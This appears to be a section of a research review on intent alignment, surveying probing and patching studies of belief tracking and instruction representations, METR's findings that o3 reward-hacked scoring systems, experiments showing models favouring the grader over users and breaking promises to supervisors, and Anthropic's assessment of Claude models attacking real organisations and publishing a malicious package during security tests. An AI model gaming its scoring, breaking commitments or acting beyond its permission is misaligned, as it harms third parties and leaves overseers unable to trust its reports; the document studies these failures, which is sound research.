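Retraining the last layer helped the image classifiers because they already recognised the birds. An agent that serves a user's intent needs information about the user as well as about objects. Somebody who says "delete the temporary files" may believe that the folder contains only junk, when it also holds the only copy of a report. If the agent represents that fact but not the user's belief, it could conclude that the user knows about the report and wants it gone. In this section, a world model therefore means a representation of the world that includes people's beliefs and aims. The probes for users' age and education are little help here, because they did no better than a classifier given only the words.

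### What a character believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about beliefs in short stories. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other did. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

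As in the earlier studies of binding, the model tags each item by its order of appearance. It stores the tags for each character and object with the corresponding drink. To answer the question, it uses the tags for Carla and the cup to find the tag "second drink", then uses that tag to fetch the word "coffee".

The researchers tested this account by patching. They wrote a second story with the characters and objects in reverse order and with new drinks, so that the right answer was the first drink, tea. They then copied the activations at the last token of this prompt into a run on the original story. Copying a layer after the 56th made the model answer "tea" in all 80 test cases, while copying a layer between the 34th and the 52nd consistently made it answer "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to both questions, so the activations copied from those earlier layers can't have contained the answer.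 They must have contained something like "first drink", which is beer in the original story.

This is good causal evidence that the model tracks who did what. If the text states that one character can see the other, the model also uses this to retrieve what the observed character did. But in these stories a character has either a correct belief or none, while the user of the shared drive has a false one. The model also only has to report the belief, not decide what to do for a person who holds it.

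### Signals of the instruction and of success

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for the instruction itself inside OLMo-2, a family of open models with versions from before and after instruction training. They used pairs of tasks that share an input. For example, given an animal's name, one task is to state its typical colour and the other is to say whether it can fly. They saved the activations at the punctuation mark that ends the instruction. They then ran the model on the animal's name with a filler token in place of the instruction, and copied the saved activations onto the filler. The right answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next words, so the model forms a summary of the instruction before it processes the input.

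Copying two layers at once helped more than the two single-layer effects added together. Tests that copy one layer at a time can therefore understate how much the instruction matters. This result is also a reason to be cautious about searches for a single dimension that produces instruction-following behaviour, such as the one Heo and others attempted in 2024.

The version of OLMo-2 without instruction training formed these summaries too. Copying the summary also improved its answers, so it makes some use of them. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded that a model needs instruction training before the summary can select which later pathways process the input. Representing an instruction and using it to control the rest of the computation therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

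Steering experiments suggest something similar. *SAIF* (2025) found internal features that affect whether a model follows simple instructions, such as to translate or summarise. Steering worked only with several features at carefully chosen strengths, and even then some outputs followed only part of the instruction.

Other probes predict whether a model will succeed before it starts its answer. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on the activations at the end of a prompt. The scores below give the chance that a probe ranks a problem the model will solve above one it won't, so guessing scores 0.5. The text baseline uses only the wording of the problem.

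| Model | Problems | Linear probe | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Programming | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The score for programming is the highest, but it improves least on its baseline. The linear probe did worse as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, even though the model solved more problems. A nonlinear probe still scored 0.76 at the high reasoning setting, so some of the information remained in a form that the linear probe missed.

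The labels in this study record whether an answer was correct, not whether the model tried to do what the user asked. A probe trained on them could predict that the shared-drive agent will fail, but not whether it will fail because it lacks information or because it is pursuing something else.

### Cheating that the model can recognise

Models sometimes act against a user's intent even though they can describe it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some models raised their scores on tests of programming and AI research by exploiting the scoring system, a practice known as reward hacking. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared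 to run almost instantly.

After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" every time. In another task, METR added instructions to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat. These had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs, including 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

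How often the model cheated depended heavily on the type of task. An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's broad set of software tasks, but it cheated more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because it could see the whole scoring function there.

METR read the model's outputs and, with OpenAI's help, checked some of its written reasoning, so none of this evidence comes from the model's internal activations. The ten answers show that o3 can judge the plan correctly when asked, but not that its activations encoded the same judgement while it was writing the plan. The question may have prompted a comparison that the model had not made.

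Models may also sometimes fail because they don't know what the user wants. On certain tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks fit the user's intention. In another task, which allowed only a few operations from a programming library, models often used forbidden ones. METR couldn't tell whether the models had learned that this raised their scores or had lost track of the instruction.

### Siding with the grader

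Reinforcement learning could encourage this behaviour, because it rewards whatever the grader, the process that scores a model's outputs, scores highly. A model that aims to please the grader is hard to detect, because it behaves like one that serves its users as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore put the two in conflict:

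1. They chose a harmless question of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension.
2. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, according to which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each wrote comprehensions.

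The grader gap is the first copy's rate minus the second's. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Documents describing only the grader's preferences would not be enough, because a model might infer that users like comprehensions too and write them for the users. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early tests.

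They applied the method to four saved copies of o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the grader was compared with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The invented documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

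| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Both tests involved a conflict between the grader and the developer, so the evidence about users comes from the coding-style experiments.

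The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method mostly identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained to cheat on programming tests. On one set of tasks, its average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

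A model can also side with the grader because it fails to recall what the other party wants. In one run, about quotation marks, the late copy of o3 recalled only the grader's preference. In another, it recalled that leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure, but it broke its promise anyway because the grader's tests would otherwise fail. Højmark and colleagues found that models did not often recall the invented facts in some tests. They examined several such explanations for the growing gap and judged none adequate, but their evidence that the gap grows comes from a single training run.

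This method uses training to change a model's information and then measures its behaviour, without reading its activations. However, Højmark and colleagues summarise some evidence from Anthropic about the internals of its model Claude Fable 5. Linear probes showed that the model represented training environments that were easier to exploit differently from harder ones. Steering against its representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using that representation.

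Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, comes closer to testing whether having the right information is enough for a model to do what the user wants. It reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. According to the company's internal analyses, the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. If that reading is right, a model can represent an action as transgressive and still take it. But representing an action as transgressive is not necessarily the same as representing what the user wants.

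### Told that it was only a simulation

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers wanted the models to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

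The company had disclosed three of the incidents in July, in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At that stage it thought that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. If so, these were failures of knowledge, and correct information should have stopped the attacks. Anthropic tested this by replaying the runs from chosen points with edited text:

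| Model | Text added | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | States that the target may be real | about 11% | 88% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | Acts outside the test environment | about 45% | about 45% |
| Internal research model | A thought that the target is real | Backs off within ten turns | 5.5% | 100% |
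| Opus 4.7 | A record of a long-established business | Acts against the real site | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access is not permitted | Acts against the real site | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | Acts against the real site | 69% | 0% |

Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems had installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In replays of the episode, evidence that the system was real changed what the model wrote about the target but not what it did. When told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, the model did not upload the package by the original route, although in 22% of these replays it then searched for a simulated way to upload it. Information about the situation therefore affected the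 model's behaviour, but a strong possibility of harming real systems wasn't enough to stop it.

Mythos 5 could also recognize signs of a real system better than its reasoning suggested. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% that way. The difference may be partly because the copies were answering a direct question. But the model did address the question during the run, when it described 72% of the results as part of the simulation.

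Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the website it was attacking belonged to a real company, but treated the site as part of the exercise because it could reach it from the test network and the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. Evidence that the model lacked permission made a difference, but further evidence that the company was real did not. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it did not have permission. In replays without such a question, it raised the issue in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. The operator's note is weaker evidence about what the model knew, because it contains a new order as well as a fact.

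The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It counted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw each piece alone counted 66%. The model backed off every time after a thought that the target was real, but a neutral thought also raised the rate of backing off, from 5.5% to 14%. When the researchers let it abandon the task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding that its original target was gone.

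Anthropic judges that the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment, recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It withdrew its earlier explanation and acknowledged that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning.

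The internal evidence is only suggestive. One of Anthropic's tools translates a model's activations into short written explanations. At 44 (19%) of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the explanations indicated a real environment. The tool can invent details, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after writing that the environment was a simulation. This time that was true, so these runs don't measure how often either model would act on the same conclusion when it was wrong.

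### Ignorance or a different aim?

Christiano's definition of intent alignment distinguishes an agent that is ignorant from one whose aim differs from the user's, but either agent could delete the report on the shared drive.

To tell them apart, a researcher would need probes for whether the report is the only copy, whether the user believes the folder contains only junk, and whether the user would object to losing the report. The examples should keep the wording of the request fixed and vary the user's wishes. For example, someone clearing a computer before selling it may want everything gone. If an automated check scores the agent's work, the examples should also include cases where the check rewards something the user doesn't want. Otherwise, a probe labelled with the user's wishes might be detecting what the check rewards.

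Even perfect probes would not reveal the agent's aim, because an agent can represent the user's wishes and the check's criteria and act on either. That takes interventions. Suppose three agents all delete the report. One lacks the fact that it is an only copy. Another has the fact and represents the user's objection, but a habit of emptying temporary folders outweighs it, much as some robots reach for a familiar object when the instruction names another. The last aims to pass a check that rewards an empty folder. Edits to their activations should have different effects:

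| Edit | Agent that lacks the fact | Agent with the habit | Agent that aims to pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| Encode the report as an only copy | Spares | Deletes | Deletes |
| Strengthen the user's objection to losing unique work | Deletes | Spares | Deletes |
| Encode the check as penalising lost work | Deletes | Deletes | Spares |

The edits should use values from real runs, as in the earlier test for the shared drive. Real agents may combine these causes or have different aims in different settings. The last column would not show whether the agent values passing the check for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not separate those motives either.

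An agent that resembles Mythos 5 would be harder to classify. Suppose the agent has nearly finished its task and encodes the report as backed up, although the folder listings show no second copy. Correcting what it encodes makes it spare the report, so in the table it looks like the agent that merely lacked a fact. A researcher could show the same listings to a fresh copy of the agent that has no task to finish, and probe both copies for the same fact. If only the fresh copy encodes that the report has no backup, the working agent's mistake probably comes from its task or its earlier actions rather than from missing evidence. Christiano's distinction is then difficult to apply, because the agent's goal may have shaped what it appears to know.
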